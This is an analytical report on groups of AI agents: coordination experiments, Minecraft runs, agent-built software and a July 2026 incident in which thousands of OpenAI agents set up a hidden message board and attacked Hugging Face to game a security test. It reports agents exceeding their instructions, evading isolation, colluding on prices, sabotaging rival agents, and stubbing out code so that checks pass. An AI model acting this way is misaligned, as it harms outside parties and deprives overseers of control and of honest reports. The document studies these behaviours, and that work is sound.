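Sending more messages did not make a group perform better. GPT-5 Mini sent the most, about 44 per task, but came third, while Gemini sent 11. Among 61 faulty messages from Gemini's groups, the most common problem was out-of-date or redundant content, as when an agent asked for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

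### Searching in parallel and having to agree

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents shared forums, code, markets and machines. The tasks range from work that agents can do in parallel to work in which each agent depends on the others.

The bug search was mostly parallel work, because if one agent missed a bug, the others' work didn't suffer. Forty-five agents, each with its own virtual machine and the same instructions, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They could use a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a place to search, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half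 of its flaws lay outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to choose where to look. Its agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

Building a program together was much harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game, and every group produced a bad one, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve. The five models differed in how they failed to coordinate. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by keeping to their own files. Only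 the Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also working a good deal on shared files.

Some failures came from agents making similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked the agents in a group to each make an impressive project, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents on similar projects ran into similar problems, though they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to cheat, all the agents cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

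Similar behaviour did the most damage where resources were scarce. Agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. In a market game, by contrast, agents colluded on prices. Groups of three to eight sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could message each other privately. Without private messages, they used the public listings to match prices to the penny.

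Anthropic also tested whether agents could judge which sources to trust. A listener chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

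In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but the private facts held by each agent, taken together, favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. As in Silo-Bench, the agents could solve the problem but failed to pool their information. A group can also fail this test by trusting its majority too much, so advising agents to be more sceptical of individual reports could make their choices worse, even though it would help against the lying scout.

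In the last experiment, three agents had conflicting goals because each had to move the same program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as hostile and sabotaged each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result even though it meant dropping what their users had asked for.

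### Fifty agents and a civilisation

In the autumn of 2026, Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into a Minecraft world and asked them to build a thriving civilisation. The labs' own post is called *Agents in Games*, according to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*. This was a single informal three-hour run with one model, so its details are better as illustrations than as evidence of what such groups usually do.

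The agents could gather materials, build, run programs, write to each other and share documents. Nobody assigned roles, but Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* recounts how a leader emerged. Ada's name came first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to her. She wrote a plan for the settlement, and others began asking her permission before they acted.

Monsters killed 22 characters on the first night, but the characters reappeared at once and lost only their equipment. After the third night, about an hour into the run, Ada nevertheless told the agents to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks. Food then ran short, and the agents responded with more administration, including a register that one of them kept of who was hungry.

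Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing someone to apply one piece of fertiliser to one wheat plant. When Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and another agent picked it up and ate it, the group held an inquiry and ruled that food must go into chests labelled with names. Of the 125 later messages that mentioned throwing, 85 were warnings against it. The agents exchanged about 5,900 messages in total but did not build a thriving civilisation.

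Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* also covers contests between teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one, a bug stopped the players from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had become so cautious in the settlement, could evidently deal with an unexpected obstacle when it had an opponent to beat.

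### Four agents and a dragon

A second Minecraft run in October ended very differently, with four agents completing their assigned task of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). To reach the dragon, players have to gather iron and diamonds, enter a second dimension for rare ingredients, and find an underground portal to a third. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes with no human help.

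Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another replied with a different plan. The agents quickly settled into roles, with one looking for food, one mining diamonds, one making tools and one preparing the portal. They died 605 times, about 25 times as often per agent per hour as the settlers, but kept going. They also wrote far less, about two messages per agent per hour compared with the settlers' 39.

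The agents were slowest at fighting the dragon itself. It killed them 69 times, and about 21 hours passed before one agent pointed out that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars kept healing the dragon. Guides to Minecraft explain this, so the agents had failed to recall or apply familiar knowledge. The agents then destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

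This is one run on the game's Easy difficulty, and Minecraft is among the most written-about games. Without a single-agent run for comparison, we can't tell how much the team added. But the run does show that a group of agents can sustain a plan for more than a day and thousands of steps, revising it many times without human help.

### Making, changing and dropping plans

Agents seldom had trouble producing a first plan. In both Minecraft runs, they produced one within minutes. In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, it made little difference whether people prescribed the roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or just told the agents to form teams.

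In AgentWorld, agents that could not communicate did slightly worse with a plan written by people than without one. The difference may be only two tasks, since the percentages fit a set of about 35. Still, Shu and colleagues plausibly suggest that an agent following a fixed plan may wait for a delivery that never comes, while an agent without one acts on what it sees.

ALEM offers evidence on what useful plans look like. Gemini used its notes to look ahead, and some of them assigned an action to each coming step, ending with handing wood to a teammate. About 18% of its notes included a fallback plan. Gemma's notes mostly recorded the current situation, and 3.5% included a fallback plan. When Tessera and colleagues removed the notes, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 13.1%, while Gemma's hardly changed.

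Both Minecraft groups revised their plans after disasters. When an enemy's fireball destroyed a pile of items, the dragon hunters posted a rule for avoiding a repeat and continued, whereas the settlers gave up the activity that had exposed them to danger. Their different goals may partly explain this. The hunters had to leave shelter to defeat a dragon, but a settlement could arguably count as a modest civilisation if it kept its members alive and stored its food in labelled chests. The groups also differed in model, size, instructions and running time, so this explanation is a guess. One way to test it would be to give the dragon goal to 50 agents and the settlement goal to four.

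### Which failures belong to the group

Several of these failures also occur in agents working alone. Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs said the settlers resembled the coding agents they use, which also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious when something looks risky. Agents that send messages about sticks nobody needs any more are similar to the lone agents in HORIZON that failed to notice a change in their environment. In AgentWorld, 40% of tasks failed even when one agent read every message and directed the rest, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

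Other failures come from habits that do little harm in one agent but cause problems in a group. One agent that checks a queue 30 times a second is a nuisance, but several doing so can block the queue for everyone. Likewise, the name a programmer gives a copy of the code matters only when 17 others choose the same one. Testing a single agent would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

The hidden-facts test is the clearest case of a group failing where a single agent would succeed, because the same models were nearly always right when one agent had all the facts. Mythos 5 largely avoided this failure, but no other model Anthropic tested scored above 36%. ALEM's results for GPT-5.4 suggest that not every capable model will coordinate as well as Mythos 5.

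## Software written by groups of agents: a browser, a compiler, a port and a chatbot

The groups of agents that wrote bad fantasy games for Anthropic had only 12 hours. Other groups have worked on software for a week or more, with better results. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had hundreds of agents write a web browser. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, his popular program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust.

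The figures in the table come from the makers' own reports: Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* and Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Running time | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
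| Cost | Not given | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Size | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines to translate |
| Who divided the work | Planner agents | Each agent chose for itself | Sumner, through about 50 workflows |
| Human part | Goal, roles and prompts | Tests, harness and some of the design | Method, workflows and daily supervision |
| Main check | A judge agent | Existing test suites and another compiler | Bun's existing tests and reviewer agents |

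Lin gives no price for the browser but mentions trillions of tokens, whereas the compiler took about two billion.

### How a shared repository coordinates agents

A repository is a folder of code with a record of every change. Git, the tool that most programmers use to share one, also works for agents. In Carlini's project, a task went through these steps:

1. **Claiming.** An agent adds a small text file, named after the task, to a folder of current tasks. If a second agent claims the same task, Git rejects the later claim and that agent has to choose something else.
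2. **Working on a copy.** The agent edits its own copy of the code, so its half-finished work cannot disturb anyone.
3. **Testing.** It runs the tests and repairs what fails.
4. **Merging.** It fetches the changes that other agents have made in the meantime. Git combines edits to different places automatically, but reports a conflict if two agents have changed the same lines. Suppose one agent has added "while" to a list of supported commands and another has added "switch" at the same spot. The agent that merges second should keep both.
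5. **Publishing.** It sends the result to the main copy and deletes its claim. A new session then starts with an empty context and reads the progress notes to find out what to do next.

Carlini's agents had no orchestrator and no other way to communicate. Their edits often conflicted, but the agents could resolve the conflicts.

No agent had to follow a plan for the full two weeks, either. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, so even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. The repository stored any information that had to last beyond a session.

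Git compares only text, however. If one agent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name, Git may find no conflict even though the program no longer works. Tests can catch such errors. Late in the compiler project, agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, until Carlini set up automatic tests that blocked such changes.

### Twenty agents doing the work of three

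Cursor's first arrangement also had no hierarchy, but it failed. The agents recorded their tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, while others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, mostly because they were waiting for the lock. That corresponds to a λ of only about 0.3 in Ord's formula for diminishing returns.

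Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The agents no longer had to wait, but they still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature.

The arrangement that worked had three roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without considering the rest. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle began afresh. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and settle conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the workers, who could already settle conflicts themselves.

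Carlini's agents managed without planners, perhaps because of how they claimed work. An agent that forgot to release a claim blocked only that task, whereas a forgotten lock in Cursor's system blocked every agent. Carlini's agents also had a long list of failing tests, each a ready-made task. Nobody has tried both arrangements on the same project with the same model, so these explanations are guesses. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than either the harness or the model.

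### Sixteen agents on one bug

The compiler agents worked well in parallel as long as there were many separate things to fix. At first, each agent took a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each took a different small open-source program and tried to compile it.

Then the sixteen agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so the group was no more useful than a single agent.

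Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler that can already compile the kernel. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the test could recompile some of them with GCC and try again. For example, if one of eight files is faulty, switching half of the remaining candidates to GCC each round finds it in three rounds. Because each agent had a different selection, each found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

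The model and the repository stayed the same throughout, so the change in the test got the agents working in parallel again. But Carlini recognised the problem and designed the test. His project is good evidence that agents can share out a list of separate jobs, and weaker evidence that they can create such a list when none exists.

### Translating half a million lines

Sumner planned much more of the work himself. He decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close to the old code as possible. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Another group of agents worked out when each piece of memory could be released, because Rust requires that information. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

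The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one folder, and one of them used a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, including the other agents' changes. Another agent used a command that deletes unfinished changes. Sumner banned these commands and later divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

The 64 agents worked in 16 teams of four. In each team, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and one applied their corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they finished the first translation in about two days. None of the translated code worked yet. Sumner then used about 16,000 compiler errors, and after those the failing tests, as a list of jobs.

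Compiler errors were an imperfect guide because agents could remove them without fixing the code. When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Agents wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code had a library close a connection later, but Rust released the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then released it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

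No agent both wrote and reviewed code. If agents had done both, two of them could have traded approvals of each other's work.

Even so, 19 known faults got through. One came from a failed handover of a kind that also happens in human teams. An agent put in a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. No later agent did, and the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

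### How good the programs are

The browser is the hardest of the three to judge. Lin's report links to the source code and shows a screenshot, but includes no results from the public tests that browser makers use. Lin answers the suspicion that the screenshot looks simple by saying that a browser is difficult to build from scratch, which is true but doesn't show how much of a browser the agents built. The million lines of code aren't a measure of quality either, since language models often write code for something the program can already do, as Carlini observes.

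Fortune (2026) reports that both Cursor and OpenAI expect AI to take on entire projects soon. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recalls in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that he had predicted somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. Lin does not claim that Cursor's browser is complete, so the experiment doesn't settle that prediction.

The compiler comes with much better evidence. It can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Its weaknesses are also clear from Carlini's report:

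- It cannot produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage.
- Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration.
- With every optimisation switched on, the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with none.

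Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new changes kept breaking existing features. He thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The press hedged on how independent the agents had been. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) mentions "minimal supervision" and warns of "key caveats", and InfoQ titled its article *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). Carlini's account supports this reservation, since he left the compiler's code to the agents but put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of their environment.

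Bun has had the most demanding trial, because people depend on it. The Rust version passed the whole existing test suite on six platforms, with over a million checks and no tests skipped or deleted. It also runs 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's measurements and fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so independent confirmation is useful. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows that the company is shipping the new version to users.

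Critics of the port have focused on its use of Rust's "unsafe" keyword. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that might misuse memory, but in code marked "unsafe" the programmer is responsible for preventing some of these errors. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days* reports a complaint that the code uses the keyword over 13,000 times, compared with 73 in a similar project written purely in Rust. Sumner replies that Bun relies on large C and C++ libraries, which Rust cannot check. About 4% of the code is inside unsafe blocks, most of which are a single line.

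The comparison with a pure Rust project is unfair, but the libraries do not account for the whole number, since Sumner expects it to fall as his team rewrites code that still follows the Zig original closely. For now, that 4% lacks some of the protection that was the reason for moving to Rust.

Another complaint is that AI wrote, reviewed and approved the whole port. Sumner supervised the agents, read much of the code and decided to merge it, but he could not have read all of it, because the change added over a million lines in 11 days. Trust in the port therefore depends mainly on the tests, and the 19 faults show that the tests miss some errors.

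### What a single agent would have done

None of the three projects has a proper single-agent baseline. According to a summary of Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor first tried one agent on the browser, but the task overwhelmed it. The summary doesn't mention whether that agent had a budget comparable to the group's.

In Bun's case, speed alone may have decided whether the project happened. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days add up to 704 agent-days, so one agent might have needed as long as two years, or less if it wasted less effort. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have taken about a year and could not have improved Bun in other ways during that time. He says his team would never have done the project that way.

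### How much was new

All three programs had extensive standards or existing code to follow. Browsers have public standards, and the code of several is public. C has a published standard, many test suites and several open-source compilers. The agents that ported Bun had the original of every file they translated.

Carlini calls his compiler a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. Programmers usually use the term for software whose developers have never studied the product they are imitating, but Opus 4.6 had very probably been trained on the code of GCC or Clang.

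Familiarity with other compilers was not enough. Opus 4.5 could presumably draw on much the same public code as Opus 4.6, but it produced a compiler that passed large test suites and could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 had to find faults in 100,000 lines of code written during the project. The compiler was a familiar kind of program that presented new combinations of familiar problems. The project was also long, but the repository allowed the work to be split into short sessions.

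The port was even less novel as a design, and most of its faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A Zig program always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but the Rust check the agents used is removed from the finished product, along with any code inside it. The agents had put a necessary update inside one of these checks, so the feature worked during development but failed in some projects after release. The code's familiar appearance seems to have misled both the agents that wrote it and the reviewers.

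### Projects without a reference

Agents can use an existing specification or test suite to learn what to build, divide the work into separate pieces, and check when a piece is finished. When the compiler agents reached the kernel, they no longer had separate pieces to work on, and coordination broke down even though the goal was clear. Somebody writing the first compiler for a new language would have no GCC to restore that division, and would need another way to isolate faults, such as compiling many small programs before attempting a large one.

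People can write a reference where none exists. Lattner concludes from the compiler that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation, and Sumner's three hours on the translation guide were a small example. But Sumner was in an unusually good position because Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. If they had been in Zig, agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake made in both the program and its test could have gone unnoticed.

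Agents can also write their own specification and tests. This should catch slips, such as a function that returns the wrong total. It is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of what users want, because a model that misunderstands the request will probably write tests with the same mistake. The fantasy games had a related problem, since an agent can easily test whether a command runs but not whether players will find the game baffling.

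A chatbot is similarly hard to evaluate, since no ordinary test suite can settle whether its answers are helpful. PyBot, a chatbot project from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would therefore be a valuable comparison. According to unconfirmed figures, hundreds of agents worked on it for nine days, sending about 175,000 messages and producing over 8,500 merged changes. Even if these figures are right, they only measure how busy the agents were. The useful evidence would be what people think of the chatbot and how much of its design came from the agents.

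## Coordination nobody designed: the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the browser, compiler and Bun port projects, people set up the agents to work together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other found a shared channel and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, while trying to pass a cybersecurity test. No person gave these agents a common goal or divided the work, so any organisation they had came from the agents themselves.

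The main evidence about how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which was written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and covers 7 to 13 July. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents that turned to each other for help were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

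### From one request for help to hundreds of assignments

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted to a message board asking for ideas. That board became the agents' main one. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

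| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The investigators sorted messages mainly by their opening words, so the categories are rough. Still, the agents evidently used the board much more to exchange information than to give orders.

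About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent decided to delegate and became the most important coordinator of the next two days. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, such as auditing its results or taking over a stalled project.

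METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true proportion of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

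This hierarchy was much looser than the one Cursor built for its browser, since other agents made about nine in ten assignments. Leadership also changed with the work. The lead coordinator of the early projects played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took over, including one that had just made an important discovery. They assigned agents to "lanes", or particular parts of the work.

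Many agents seem to have chosen their own work. The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list each agent's motives. It listed an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for only 25 of them, and the hope of learning something about how the test was scored for 97. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because the project looked useful to them.

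### HOLD, VETO and a mailbox nobody used

Agents working on the same things soon interfered with each other, and they developed rules to prevent it. An agent used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposed action. The "owner" of a shared resource was the agent responsible for it.

In one team, only one agent was supposed to write to a shared file. The file disappeared, and its owner did not reply. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that another agent had once waited and then stepped in, so it did the same, announcing a countdown during which others could object. Nobody objected, so it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and held off writing.

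The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead before anyone could answer. Another found that something it had put on HOLD had been changed anyway. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that had ignored requests to pause and was blocking another agent's queue.

In Carlini's compiler project, Git automatically rejected a second claim to the same task. On the message board, nothing enforced a HOLD, so it worked only if the other agents read it in time and chose to respect it. They often did, even though nobody had taught them the board's rules. But there were several hundred agents, and a HOLD failed if even one ignored it, so it gave weak protection to anything they shared.

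On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where other agents could leave it messages, because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. It announced the mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it.

About five hours later, a different agent ran into the same problem and invented the mailbox again, apparently without knowing about the first attempt. Within minutes it looked for a colleague's mailbox to write to, but the colleague didn't have one yet. The colleague wrote to the new mailbox about five hours later and eventually set up its own. The next morning, another agent looked into somebody else's mailbox, reasoned that such a list would be shorter than the main one, and copied the idea. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. The agent's own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

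The second invention was in one sense wasted effort, because the solution was already on the board, but an agent that cannot read everything will sometimes reinvent what it has missed. The convention also had to be useful to two agents before it was useful to any others, which may be why the first mailbox failed and the second, between two agents with the same task, succeeded.

Agents adopted another rule after an accident on 13 July, when one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. They began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

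Human organisations commonly use mailboxes, vetoes and signatures, and the models had certainly encountered them in training. The agents' achievement was to recognise which familiar device fitted a problem that had just arisen, and to get other agents to adopt it.

### What one agent could not have done alone

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent working alone could never observe what happened next. In a group, one agent could submit while the others kept running and observed the result. Several agents volunteered to end their runs early to give the rest information about the scoring. Most attempts produced nothing useful, but one on 11 July revealed a small detail. METR considers some experiments of this kind impossible for a lone agent, which makes them the clearest benefit of working as a group.

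They also required agents to give up their own chances of success. The lead coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent's task was probably lost already and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

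METR noticed no free-riding, though agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks. This supports Ethan Mollick's argument that groups of agents avoid some problems of human organisations. But the same willingness to help also spread bad ideas. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions and joined anyway, sometimes because others were already doing it. OpenAI observes that agents did not consistently question goals that other agents passed to them.

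Other advantages of the group are harder to separate from speed. The first agent's notes remained after its budget ran out, but a lone agent can also continue earlier work by restarting with good notes. Hundreds of agents could use one agent's discovery within hours, but a single agent with the whole group's budget might have made the same discovery later. OpenAI believes that pooling work made the group much more capable than any individual agent. METR judges that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones, but adds that knowing how hard those milestones were would require further experiments.

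### Days of work on a mistaken belief

In the period METR studied, the agents never reached their main goal, which was a general way to pass the test on tasks they could not solve. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary of the full report that within four hours the agents had a method for producing the expected answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so submitting it would have been enough to pass.

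The agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on. OpenAI reports that none of this activity improved their scores.

A single agent could have misread the situation in the same way. The group should have been better placed to correct the mistake, because some members could submit the answer and let the others see whether it passed. The lead coordinator understood this and wanted the volunteers' experiments to reveal whether the scorer had given a pass or a fail, but METR did not find that any of them had. The agents identified the most useful question but could not get an answer to it, whereas the compiler agents could run a test to find out whether a change worked.

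Smaller projects suffered from wrong beliefs too. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted and wiped part of an agent's recent memory. One agent asked whether others had seen this, and soon many were comparing their experiences. Their first theory was that the computers had run out of memory, but reports of restarts where memory use was low contradicted it. The group could learn this faster than an individual, since one agent saw few restarts. But agents also announced patterns based on very little data. One predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came. Eventually an agent set up automatic logs, which seem to have revealed one minor detail about the restarts.

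METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The number of messages doesn't indicate how useful the coordination was, as the Minecraft settlers showed. The lead coordinator itself identified duplicated work as a concern.

### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the investigators' AI model had picked out as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

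The loss of the coordinators is only one possible cause of the group's decline. Many ordinary members disappeared along with them, the attack had failed to produce the information about scoring that agents were looking for, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained. Any of these could explain much of the decline. Measuring how much the coordinators mattered would require stopping only them and leaving the other agents running.

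Some organisation seems to have survived. A new coordinator emerged on 13 July and introduced signed messages, apparently so that other agents could be sure who had issued a HOLD or a VETO. After the period METR studied, a later set of agents found the board and also began signing their messages. A written convention can outlast the agents that invented it, as the progress notes did in the compiler project.

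### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. One reader commenting on the report's LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have.

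The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of activity on the main board. No one could read so much in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

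They warn that the AI analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They also searched all the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to read much of the output. I therefore trust the overall scale more than the finer claims about organisation. The estimate of 10% of assignments is particularly uncertain because it compares figures counted in two different ways.

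The transcripts come only from agents that had used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They show how agents behaved once they had found each other, but not how often agents in general would organise themselves.

### How new the situation was

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it likely that the July agents had already encountered something like the board, so their organisation is weaker evidence of generalisation than it would be if the board had been new to them. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI cleared this first board in early July while repairing the system it was on. The agents rebuilt it within days by what Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its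 own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) calls a completely different mechanism.

Clearing the board deleted the old messages but did not undo any changes that training had already made to the weights. When OpenAI first presented the history at a security conference, Willison wondered whether the company had said "training run" but meant an evaluation, which would not have changed the weights. The technical report confirms that the internal research model was in training while the first board existed. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. The July agents could not reread their predecessors' messages, but they had probably learned that looking for other agents was worthwhile.

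In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "absolutely wild". But an event can surprise investigators even when the model has practised much of the behaviour involved.

The notes from May are better evidence of generalisation. OpenAI believes that they grew out of multi-agent training, in which models receive tools for delegating work and exchanging messages with agents on the same task. The agents that left the notes had no such tools and often had different tasks. If OpenAI is right, the agents carried a habit of cooperation into a setting where nobody intended it. But they could also have learned the idea from human writing, where leaving a note for whoever comes next is common. Training the same model without multi-agent tasks would show whether the notes still appeared.

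Without the messages from before the board was cleared, we cannot tell which of the July rules the agents invented and which they had used before. OpenAI describes the July protocol as more structured than the earlier one, which suggests that some of it was new. But METR saw only one transcript from that earlier period, and in it an agent was already discussing instructions from another agent that seemed to be coordinating the work.

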